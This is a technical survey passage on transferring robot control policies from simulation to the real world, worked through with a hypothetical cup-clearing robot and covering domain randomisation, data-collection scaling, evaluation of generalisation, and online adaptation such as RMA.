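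Suppose a safe fast pull earns a return of 1, a safe slow pull earns 0.9 because it takes longer, and a fallen cup earns 0. If 5% of the simulated tables have friction between 0.1 and 0.2 and the rest have more, the fast pull averages 0.95. A policy that can't distinguish the tables will learn the fast pull and drop the cup on every slippery one. Worst-case training would produce a policy that uses the slow pull on every table.

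Training for the average therefore depends on both the limits of the range and how often each value occurs. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution gives values near it almost no probability. Worst-case training avoids this problem, but one unrealistic value in $\Xi$ can determine the whole policy. Tobin and colleagues mention earlier work by Rajeswaran and others, which tried a related adversarial method but did not demonstrate transfer to a real robot.

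### Friction inside the range, outside it and on a wet table

Suppose the developers train with friction from 0.2 to 0.6, and the policy learns to pull at 28 cm/s. On a real table with friction of 0.4, the cup slides 1 cm and stays on, but on a polished table with friction of 0.1, it slides 4 cm and falls. The developers had no warning of this because the trained policy kept the cup on every simulated table. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that randomisation does not guarantee that the real system lies within the chosen ranges.

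A wet table is harder to cover. The simulator gives each table one constant friction coefficient, but friction on a film of water can change with speed, and a wet patch may end halfway along the cup's path. Extending the range of coefficients down to 0.1 might prevent falls, but the robot would then pull slowly on dry tables too. If the simulator draws friction and appearance independently, the policy would also learn to ignore shiny patches instead of slowing down for them, because they would be no more likely to be slippery. The developers would need to simulate patches that both look wet and are slippery, even if the physics are crude.

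Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding torques at the robot's joints, but that the simulator's equations limit what form those torques can take. For example, if a simple motor model's equations leave out a way that friction varies with speed, no choice of parameter values can reproduce it.

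They therefore generated the extra torques with a small neural network that took the robot's state as input, and they gave the network new random weights in every episode. They report that a full-sized humanoid trained this way coped better with unfamiliar physics than one trained by ordinary randomisation. But the network acts only on the joints, so the method offers no obvious way to link a table's wet appearance to its friction.

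### The cost of ranges that are too wide

The developers might respond to the fallen cup by making every range very wide. Suppose they train with friction as low as 0.1, and values near that limit occur often enough that the policy learns to pull at 19 cm/s. If every table in the homes the robot serves has friction of at least 0.3, the robot could safely pull at 34 cm/s, so each pull takes about 1.8 times as long as necessary.

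*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off. More randomisation made policies more robust but eventually limited their performance by making them conservative. Very wide ranges can also slow training, and may make a task that needs precise movement impossible to learn. A later section covers one remedy, a policy with memory that estimates the friction from the cup's first movements.

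### Finding the error from a few real pulls

Counting successes is a poor way to check the ranges. A policy that drops 10% of cups has a 59% chance of completing five pulls without a fall. Measuring how far the cup slides is more informative, because each slide gives an estimate of the friction, $\mu = v^2/(2gd)$. The developers can pull a cup at two speeds in the middle of the table, where it has plenty of room:

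| Table | Slide at 20 cm/s | Slide at 30 cm/s | Estimated friction | What to change if training used 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry wood | 5 mm | 11 mm | About 0.4 both times | Nothing |
| Polished | 20 mm | 46 mm | About 0.1 both times | Extend the range |
| Wet | 10 mm | 46 mm | About 0.2, then 0.1 | Add the missing effect to the simulator |

On the wet table, the estimate changes with speed, which a constant coefficient can't explain. Several pulls at each speed would show whether the change is larger than the measurement error. If the effect is too hard to simulate, the developers can collect real data on wet tables or exclude wet tables from the operating conditions.

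To find out whether a range is too wide, the developers can measure friction on a sample of tables and train a second policy with a narrower range around the results. If both policies keep the cups on the real tables but the second is faster, the wide range is slowing the robot down. The developers should leave some slippery tables out of the sample and use them for testing, because otherwise they may make the range too narrow without noticing.

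The cause may also lie in the images. To check, the developers can replay the real robot's motor commands in the simulator, starting from the same positions. If the simulated arm and cup follow the real path and fail in the same way, the physics are probably accurate, and the policy chose the wrong commands from what its cameras showed.

### Randomised images

Tobin and colleagues tested whether a network trained only on crude simulated images could locate real objects. For each image, they varied the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table. They also covered every surface with random colours, gradients or checks. These didn't need to look realistic, because the aim was to make the network rely on shape rather than colour or texture.

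On 480 real webcam images of eight simple shapes, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter, but the network only estimated positions and a separate program controlled the arm.

Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision network in simulation to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomisation, its error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Developers who compared only the simulated results would therefore have chosen the network that performed far worse on real images.

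Randomising images isn't always necessary. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that some policies transferred from simulation to a real robot finger without image randomisation. Their vision layers were pretrained on simulated images of the same apparatus, which is a much narrower setting than an unfamiliar kitchen.

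For an arm working at a table, varying the scene's geometry in simulation seems to matter more than varying its appearance. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared the effects of varying background, lighting, irrelevant objects, table height and camera position. Of these five factors, table height and camera position improved real-world success the most, though varying all five together worked best. This fits the LIBERO-Plus results, in which changing the camera viewpoint caused the largest average drop in performance.

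### Automatic widening and the Rubik's cube

Setting dozens of ranges by hand takes a long time. Akkaya and colleagues, at OpenAI, automated it for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulator set to the measured values. It regularly tests the policy with one parameter held at a limit of its range and the others drawn at random. For an upper limit $\phi$, with $\bar{p}$ for the policy's average performance there, the rule is

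$$\phi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi + \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \ge t_H \\ \phi - \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \le t_L \\ \phi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper limit of the range rises by a step $\Delta$ when performance reaches the high threshold $t_H$ and falls when performance drops to the low threshold $t_L$. Lower limits move in the opposite direction. The policy therefore learns to handle easy conditions before it is trained on hard ones. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², a much wider range than a robot would encounter on Earth.

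On the simpler task of turning a block, a policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successful turns in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic widening averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The Rubik's cube was harder, and each policy had ten real trials:

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's face angles | Half of a full scramble | Full scramble |
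|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic widening, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic widening, months at a larger scale | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The 20% figure comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Success required a great deal of computing as well as wider ranges, since the two-week version also failed every time. The longer project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The system wasn't end to end, because a separate vision network estimated the cube's position and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

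For the cup-clearing robot, automatic widening would remove much of the tuning, but it can only widen parameters the simulator already has, so training would still not cover the wet table.

### A teacher that sees the true state

Training from camera images is slow because the simulator has to render every image and the network has to learn to interpret images while it learns to act. Teacher-student training separates these two kinds of learning. A teacher policy is first trained by reinforcement learning on the simulator's true state $x$, such as the exact position and weight of each cup. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from observations $o$ alone, and only the student runs on the real robot.

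The student usually learns by DAgger, with the teacher taking the place of the human expert and supplying corrections at almost no cost.

The method can fail when the teacher acts on information the student can't get. Suppose the teacher lifts empty mugs at 30 cm/s and mugs half full of coffee at 10 cm/s, but the student's camera is at table height and can't show how full a mug is. If the two kinds are equally common and the student learns the average action, it lifts every mug at 20 cm/s and may spill the coffee. A policy trained on reward, with a large enough penalty for spills, would lift every mug slowly, or start slowly and sense the weight. The humanoid project with 32,768 simulators added a reward term to the student's training and gave that term 90% of the weight in the later stages.

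*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much performance can be lost between teacher and student. The teachers succeeded in 90% to 95% of simulated attempts at three assembly tasks. The camera-based student inserted a peg in 55% of simulated attempts and 85% of real ones, but it inserted a drawer in 84% of simulated attempts and only 15% of real ones. Its simulated scores therefore ranked the drawer as easier than the peg, when it was harder on the real robot.

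### Learning directly from images

DRIFT, a method by Marangola and colleagues, trains the camera-based policy directly with PPO, without a teacher. To make this practical, it uses vision layers already trained on natural images and keeps them frozen, which reduces computation and stops them from specialising in simulated images. Only the value function, which the robot doesn't need in use, receives the true state.

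They compared DRIFT with a student that had the same architecture, camera and computing budget. Training varied friction, lighting, textures and camera position, and replaced the background with natural photographs. Both policies then controlled a real arm without further training:

| Task | DRIFT, simulation | DRIFT, real | Student, simulation | Student, real | Real attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
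| Inserting a peg with 2 mm clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Picking up a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |

The differences on the first two tasks are too large to be due to chance variation between attempts. However, the researchers trained each method three times and reported the run that did best on the real robot, so a typical run could do worse. DRIFT also kept more of its skill on four objects that were not used in training, picking them up in 88.8% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for the student.

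The choice of vision layers mattered as much as the training method. With two alternative sets of vision layers, DRIFT still inserted the peg in about 73% of simulated attempts, but in only 3.3% and 10.0% of real ones. Developers therefore have to test such designs on a real robot to choose between them.

### From one table to many simulated homes

The DRIFT tests used a laboratory arm, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar homes. *MolmoB0T* (2026) is closer to the cup-clearing robot's task. Its developers used more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes and varied the lighting, surfaces, cameras, friction and weight distribution of objects. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations, and the policy learned by imitating them.

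In 120 real-world trials across four settings at two institutions, the resulting VLA picked up and placed objects in 79.2% of attempts, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on real robot data. The paper attributes the advantage to the simulated data, but the choice of network must account for much of it, because a second network trained on the same data, with the design of the older π0, reached only 46.5%.

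A mobile robot with a policy specialised for doors did much worse, opening them in two of nine attempts, although hardware faults disrupted the trials. The tabletop result is good evidence that varied simulation can prepare an arm for unfamiliar objects and rooms. The door trials were too few and too different to show whether it can also prepare a robot that must drive up to the table and position itself.

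## Widening coverage with real-world data

Some conditions, such as the wet table, are too hard to simulate well, so developers need recordings from real homes. These recordings are expensive because a person has to perform every demonstration. The developers of the cup-clearing robot therefore have to choose between recording many demonstrations in each of a few homes and a few in each of many homes.

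### More places or more demonstrations

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of each choice. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People gave the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that recorded its movements, so they could work in different places without transporting a robot. Each policy learned a single task by imitation. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat.

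For each task, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations per object or place, using 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They then trained policies on between 1 and 32 objects or places, with different shares of the demonstrations, and tested them on objects and in places not used in training. A tester awarded points for each step of the task, and a perfect attempt scored 1.

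Adding objects or places helped far more than adding demonstrations. With 8 training objects, the policies scored above 0.8 on new objects in the same place, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Generalising to new places was harder, but scores there also rose with the number of training places, even with the same total number of demonstrations.

With 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own object, scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore advise collectors to record 50 demonstrations with one object in each place, though they note that harder tasks may need more.

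When trained on data from 32 places and tested in eight new places with new objects, the policies succeeded in 85.0% of attempts at pouring and 92.5% of attempts at placing the mouse. The researchers then followed their own advice on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and achieved success rates of 87.5% and 90.0%. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon.

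Moving to a new home takes longer if the collectors have to bring the robot. Suppose each move takes three hours and each demonstration two minutes. Recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 homes then takes about 149 hours. In the same time, collectors who visited only eight homes could record 3,760 demonstrations instead of 1,600. But if clearing cups is like the tasks in the study, almost all the demonstrations after the first 400 would be wasted.

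The small gain that Chen and colleagues got from doubling their demonstrations in one workspace supports the same conclusion. The 96-robot fleet also added practice but no new places, since it worked at a single site.

The 32 places were enough only because the policy began with vision layers already trained on ordinary images. On the pouring task, the policy scored 0.90 when training continued to update these layers, 0.00 when they stayed frozen, and 0.03 when they started from random values instead. DRIFT, the simulation method in the previous section, transferred to a real arm with frozen vision layers, so developers have to test whether freezing works for each training method.

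### The cost of high reliability

Lin and colleagues found that the remaining error, $1 - S$ for a score $S$, roughly followed a power law in the number of places, $N$, each with its own object:

$$1 - S \approx \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

For the mouse task, they predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. Since 32 places gave a score of 0.93, $\alpha$ is about 0.5, and halving the remaining error takes nearly four times as many places. The prediction is uncertain because it extends a line through six data points to 37 times as many places as the study used. Some error might also remain no matter how many places the data cover, but six points were too few to estimate how much.

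If the cup-clearing robot moves each cup successfully 90% of the time, it clears a table of six cups 53% of the time. To clear all six in 95% of attempts, it needs a success rate of about 99.1% per cup. If the cup task follows the same curve as the mouse task, reaching that rate would take data from more than a thousand homes, though this estimate is rough.

Collectors may be able to reduce this number by choosing what to vary. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) uses separate scaling curves for different factors to guide collection. If lighting mattered much less than table height, the cup-clearing team could look for homes with unusually high or low tables and not try to vary the lighting.

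### Borrowing variety from other data

Another option is to get variety from cheaper sources. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe the training of Physical Intelligence's VLA for wheeled robots with two arms. They had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources. They then removed some of these sources to see what each one contributed:

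| Source | What it adds | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms in many homes | More homes, because these arms are lighter and easier to transport | Worse at chores and at picking up the object named in a request |
| Various robots in laboratories | More tasks and kinds of robot | Worse at chores and at picking up the named object |
| Images and text from the web | Knowledge of what objects look like and what people call them | No clear effect on chores in one experiment and a loss in another; worse at picking up unfamiliar kinds of object |
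| Subtask labels, such as "pick up the pillow" | Examples of how a chore breaks down into steps | Worse at chores |
| Step-by-step instructions from people | Examples of which step to choose next | Worse at chores |

The labels and instructions matter because π0.5 works in two stages. Given a request $g$, the network first writes a subtask $\hat{g}$ and then computes actions for that subtask:

$$\pi(a, \hat{g} \mid o, g) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{g})\; \pi(\hat{g} \mid o, g)$$

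A single network does both jobs, whereas many earlier systems used two. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training data, because a version that learned from subtask labels but did not write out subtasks during use performed second best, after the full model.

Black and colleagues also tested, on a larger scale, how the number of places in the training data affects performance. They trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so only the number of places varied. Average performance on four chores in unfamiliar test rooms generally improved as the number of places grew. With 104 places, the policy did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

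This supports Lin and colleagues' advice for longer chores and moving robots. However, even the version trained on data from three homes had already learned from fixed arms in many others, so the experiment doesn't show how well data from three homes would work alone. Without the other data sources, performance was significantly worse, even for a policy trained in the test rooms. Matching a policy trained in the test rooms shows only that unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main problem, and both policies could still fail for other reasons.

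The researchers also ran π0.5 in three real homes, where it put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. They report consistent success, but their scoring gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. They also report that the robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind its own arm, and that it tended to open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

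### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and published the results on 17 September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure had collected no data in these homes and fixed the scoring rules in advance. Figure used one unchanging policy for each chore. It gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The success rates below come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

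| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy | 40% |
| Folding towels | Fold every towel with its corners within an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel | 62% |
| Making a bed | Bring the pillows and both duvet corners to the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |

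Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials overall, or 56%. Chance alone could move that rate by about 5 points either way, and by more if trials in the same home tended to succeed or fail together.

The strict rule makes these rates look low beside partial-credit scores. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, a robot with a 40% success rate for the whole room would have a partial-credit score of about 94%, its success rate per toy.

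Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the robots were "doing tasks without any new training". This applies only to the homes and the objects in them, because Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, as Market Business News explains in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how the robot would handle a chore it has never practised, such as clearing cups.

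Figure attributes the result to pretraining on Index, its collection of videos of people going about everyday activities, recorded with a phone app and wearable cameras. According to Levi, Figure says the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it gains 400 hours, the length of π0.5's mobile-robot recordings, in under 12 minutes. However, videos of people contain no robot motor commands.

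To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained a second policy with the same design and chore data but no pretraining. Infobae reports a 9% success rate for this policy, while Levi reports 8.3%. Since 8.3% doesn't round to 9%, either one rate is wrong or the two cover different trials. Over 420 trials, the two rates would mean about 38 and 35 successes, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with 237.

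The choice of comparison matters more, because the second policy started from random values and so had no pretraining on web images either. Lin and colleagues' policy also failed almost completely when its vision layers started from random values. Figure's experiment is good evidence that pretraining on Index is better than no pretraining, but it doesn't show that Index is better than the web data most VLAs start from.

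Figure also reports that its model predicts physical movement more accurately with more pretraining data, according to NOWnews. Better prediction doesn't guarantee more completed chores, because Lin and colleagues found that a policy's prediction error on held-out recordings often didn't correspond to its performance on a real robot.

All these results come from Figure, and Gulf News notes in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that they have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Market Business News, the company cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

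### The air fryer in the training data

Figure used an AI model, with human review, to check that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in the data for the three chores. As Infobae describes it, the check covered only the chore data. Index has more than 16 million videos, some of which may well show similar towels. It becomes harder to establish that a test is new as the training set grows.

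Physical Intelligence faced this problem with π0.7, released in April 2026. Its post *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning the policy recombined skills from different tasks to solve new problems. The best-known example was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder reports in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that the policy failed at this task on its own but succeeded when a person coached it step by step.

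The team searched the training data and found two related episodes. According to Live in the Future's *Robotics*, a different robot pushed an air fryer closed in one, and another robot put a plastic bottle inside an air fryer in the other.

Physical Intelligence says the policy combined fragments of what it had learned, which co-founder Sergey Levine calls "remixing things in new ways" in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. Neither episode contained the whole task, so the policy can't have succeeded by copying either one. But the appliance was not completely new to it, and the coach supplied the order of the steps, which is a large part of recombining skills. The result is better evidence that π0.7 can carry out familiar kinds of steps on an unfamiliar appliance than that it can work out how to use the appliance.

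### Finding the nearest training episodes

Calling the air fryer "seen" or "unseen" leaves out what matters, which is how the test differs from the closest training episodes. The taxonomy by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, introduced earlier and known as ★-Gen, gives names to these differences. It asks whether a change to a task affects the images, the best actions or the meaning of the instruction, and divides these further into separate axes. For the cup-clearing robot, some of them might look like this:

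| Axis | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Visual | The camera image is darker |
| Appearance of the object | Visual | The mug is red instead of white |
| Appearance of the scene | Visual | The wall behind the table has a new colour |
| Position of the object | Behavioural | The mug stands at the far edge |
| Shape of the object | Behavioural | The mug is much wider |
| New object | Behavioural | A wine glass replaces the mug |
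| Parts of the scene that affect the movement | Behavioural | The table is higher |

★-Gen compares each test with a base task that people choose. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, extend the comparison to a whole training set with a method called RADAR. A training episode is a *visual match* if its first image could have come from the test, and a *behavioural match* if its actions would also be the best ones in the test. RADAR then puts each test in one of three classes:

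- **Familiar:** at least one training episode matches in both ways.
- **Visually new:** no episode matches in both ways, but at least one is a behavioural match.
- **Behaviourally new:** no episode is a behavioural match.

A behaviourally new test can look exactly like a training episode if only the request has changed.

People can't compare a test with a million episodes, so RADAR first narrows the search:

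1. A VLA processes the first image and the instruction of every training episode, and RADAR stores a list of numbers, $\phi$, from inside the network.
2. RADAR computes the same kind of list for the test and selects the nearest episodes, usually 20 to 50. The distance between two lists is

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\phi_{\text{test}} \cdot \phi_{\text{train}}}{\lVert\phi_{\text{test}}\rVert \, \lVert\phi_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

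3. A vision-language model compares the test with each selected episode along the ★-Gen axes, and decides whether the difference is visual, behavioural or too small to matter.
4. RADAR combines these decisions into one of the three classes.

The method uses a VLA in the first step because a VLA trained on plenty of robot data tends to respond more strongly to changes that require different actions. An ordinary vision network may respond more strongly to a new tablecloth than to a moved cup.

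Gao and colleagues tested RADAR on three groups of tasks for a two-armed robot, where they knew the right answers. In more than 96% of cases that required a matching episode, the search found at least one. The comparison step was less reliable. The table gives the share of tests that the strongest model on the first two tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified correctly:

| Task | Familiar | Visually new | Behaviourally new | All tests |
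|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Unzipping a lunch bag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| Folding a dress | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.2% |

In the lunch bag and dress tasks, the model often missed subtle differences, such as a slightly rotated bag or a dress of another size. When the model misjudges a behaviourally new test, the test always appears more familiar than it is. Developers who relied on RADAR for such tasks would therefore tend to underestimate how demanding their tests were for the policy.

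RADAR can also correct human judgement. In one benchmark, people had classed some tests as familiar even though someone was standing in the background, but RADAR classed them as visually new. The researchers also compared 35 tests with Bridge V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found no episode with the exact behaviour any test required.

RADAR uses only the first image and the instruction, so it can't detect differences that appear once the robot starts to move. It would probably class an opaque, half-full mug as familiar if the training data included the same mug empty. The three classes are also broad. Both the sweet potato test, since neither air-fryer episode contained the whole task, and a test that required a movement found nowhere in the data would probably count as behaviourally new. Because RADAR needs the training data, outsiders can't use it to check claims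 about a private collection such as Index.

Gao and colleagues suggest using RADAR to find gaps in coverage. The developers of the cup-clearing robot could do this before collecting more data, because they have their own existing data. A homeowner could send a photograph of the table, taken from roughly the height of the robot's camera, and the developers could pair it with the request they plan to test. If RADAR classes the pair as behaviourally new, the home is a good candidate for the next 50 demonstrations. If RADAR classes it as familiar and the mugs there are not full, the collectors probably do not need to visit.

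## Adapting to changed conditions during use

However many homes the collectors visit, the cup-clearing robot will meet mugs, tabletops and floors unlike those in its training data. Some differences, such as the weight of a half-full mug, show only once the robot moves. Researchers use the word "adaptation" for three different ways of coping with them:

| Kind of adaptation | What changes | Time it takes | Example |
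|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with fixed weights | The information the policy receives or remembers | From a fraction of a second to a few attempts | A mug feels heavy, so the robot lifts it more slowly |
| Updating weights on the robot | The network's parameters on one robot | From seconds to hours | The robot goes on training with images of the new kitchen |
| Central retraining | The parameters of every robot | Until the next release | Developers add recordings of failures and send out a new version |

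A robot that adapts without changing its weights still runs the policy that the developers tested, although its behaviour depends on its recent experience. If adaptation changes the weights, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Why an uncertain policy should probe

A policy can perform perfectly in training and still never learn to try something different after a mistake. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a guessing game. An agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly. After each wrong guess, it loses a point and guesses again at the same picture.

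An agent trained to label pictures with a form of Q-learning either guessed a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Training had never penalised this repetition, because the agent could learn the right label for every training picture. Two altered versions did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

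The same reasoning applies to an unfamiliar steel tumbler. Suppose exactly one of three grasps will hold it: from the side (probability 0.6), from the top (0.3), or by the handle (0.1). Each failed attempt carries a penalty of 1, and the robot stops after 20 attempts.

| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always grasp from the side | 0.4 × 20 = 8.0 |
| Pick a grasp at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | About 1.7 |
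| Try the side, then the top, then the handle | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

The best strategy requires remembering which grasps have failed. Without memory, the robot does best by choosing a grasp at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state. Here the hidden part is which world the agent is in. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ are compatible with several worlds $\mathcal{M}$, each with a probability $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$. One of them is real and stays the same throughout the episode. The expected return in use is

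$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's return in world $\mathcal{M}$. The equation holds only if the probabilities assumed before training were right.

The best policy for this objective sometimes takes an action solely to learn about its conditions, even though the action would be useless if the robot already knew them. For example, nudging a mug before lifting it can prevent a spill if the robot doesn't know the mug's weight, but there is no reason to do it otherwise. Ordinary training won't teach this behaviour to a policy that can recognise every mug in the training kitchens, because the policy gains nothing from nudging them.

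To approximate the objective, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of a video game's training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them. The combined policy beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. But it chooses actions from the current observation alone, so it can hedge by acting at random but can't remember what it learned from earlier actions.

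### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A walking robot needs to adapt before it falls, so it can't spend several attempts finding out about the ground. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a 12 kg four-legged robot to infer the conditions from its last half second of movement. The robot had no camera. It sensed its joint positions and velocities, its tilt, and which feet were touching the ground. Training took place entirely in simulation:

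1. The simulator varies friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. A list of 17 numbers, $e$, describes the current conditions.
2. One network, the encoder $\mu$, compresses the list into eight numbers, $z = \mu(e)$. Another network, the base policy, chooses target positions for the 12 joints, $a_t = \pi(o_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$. PPO trains both networks together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer.
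3. On the real robot nobody knows $e$, so an adaptation module, $\phi$, learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 observations and actions. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert^2$.
4. During this second stage, the simulated robot acts on the module's own estimates. The data therefore include the results of bad estimates, as in DAgger.
5. On the real robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second. The base policy uses the latest estimate available.

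The estimate is possible because the same command moves the legs differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor. The eight numbers in the estimate don't have to match any physical quantity, as long as they lead to the right action.

The training terrain was uneven but rigid. The real tests also included surfaces that sink, entangle the feet or drop away:

| Real terrain | Success rate |
|---|---|
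| Sand, mud, tall vegetation | 100% |
| Memory-foam mattress, uneven foam | 100% |
| Oily plastic, with plastic-wrapped feet | 90% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% |
| A 15 cm step down | 80% |
| Stairs on a hiking trail | 70% |

The indoor comparisons used only five trials per setting, so a robot that succeeds 55% of the time would pass all five about one time in 20. The simulated comparison is more precise because it used 3,000 episodes per method. The full system succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% it reached when given the true $z$. A single policy trained by domain randomisation, with no estimate of the conditions, succeeded in 62.4%. A similar module could help the cup-clearing robot pull cups quickly on dry tables and slowly on slippery ones.

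Later locomotion work has varied more than a fixed list of physical parameters. Cha and colleagues, for example, apply random joint torques, which can stand in for effects that a list like $e$ leaves out. Kumar and colleagues named vision as the next step because their robot sometimes failed after a sudden drop it couldn't see. Figure's Helix 02 has cameras, but only the layers above its balance layer use them.

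### An 8 kg load after training with 0 to 5 kg

Suppose owners can put a crate of crockery on the cup-clearing robot's base. The robot weighs 20 kg, and the developers trained its driving policy with loads of 0 to 5 kg. One owner loads 8 kg. The wheels push with 56 N and the robot accelerates at 2 m/s². Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a total mass of 28 kg, so the load is 8 kg. Such an estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 1 kg.

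The adaptation module doesn't simply output this reading. Minimising squared error teaches it the average load in the training episodes that produced similar readings:

$$\hat{m} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\left[m \mid \text{reading}\right]$$

No training episode had a load above 5 kg, so this average can't exceed 5 kg. If the training loads were spread evenly and the module learned the average perfectly, it would give these estimates:

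| True load and reading | Estimate | Standard deviation of the training loads that fit the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 2.9 kg | 0.9 kg |
| 5 kg | 4.2 kg | 0.6 kg |
| 8 kg | 4.7 kg | 0.3 kg |

The estimate is least accurate for the 8 kg load, yet the spread is smallest there, because only training loads close to 5 kg even roughly match the reading. A module that also output its uncertainty would therefore give the lowest uncertainty for its worst estimate. The module in RMA does not output an uncertainty.

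Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and should stop within 50 cm. The policy brakes with 24.7 N, based on an estimated total mass of 24.7 kg. The real total is 28 kg, so the robot needs about 57 cm to stop and may hit the table, unless its cameras show the problem in time.

A real network may not follow the formula for readings outside its training data, and its estimate could be 5 kg, 7 kg or an implausible value. Controllers do sometimes work well beyond their training range. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads of up to 6 kg, and their robot carried 12 kg with a high success rate. But the method gives no way to predict how far beyond that range a controller will work.

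The module can also mistake one condition for another. If the robot is empty but drives on a thick carpet that resists its motion with 16 N, the remaining 40 N accelerates its 20 kg at 2 m/s². The reading is again 8 kg and the estimate again 4.7 kg. The carpet helps brake the robot, which stops after about 25 cm, far short of the table.

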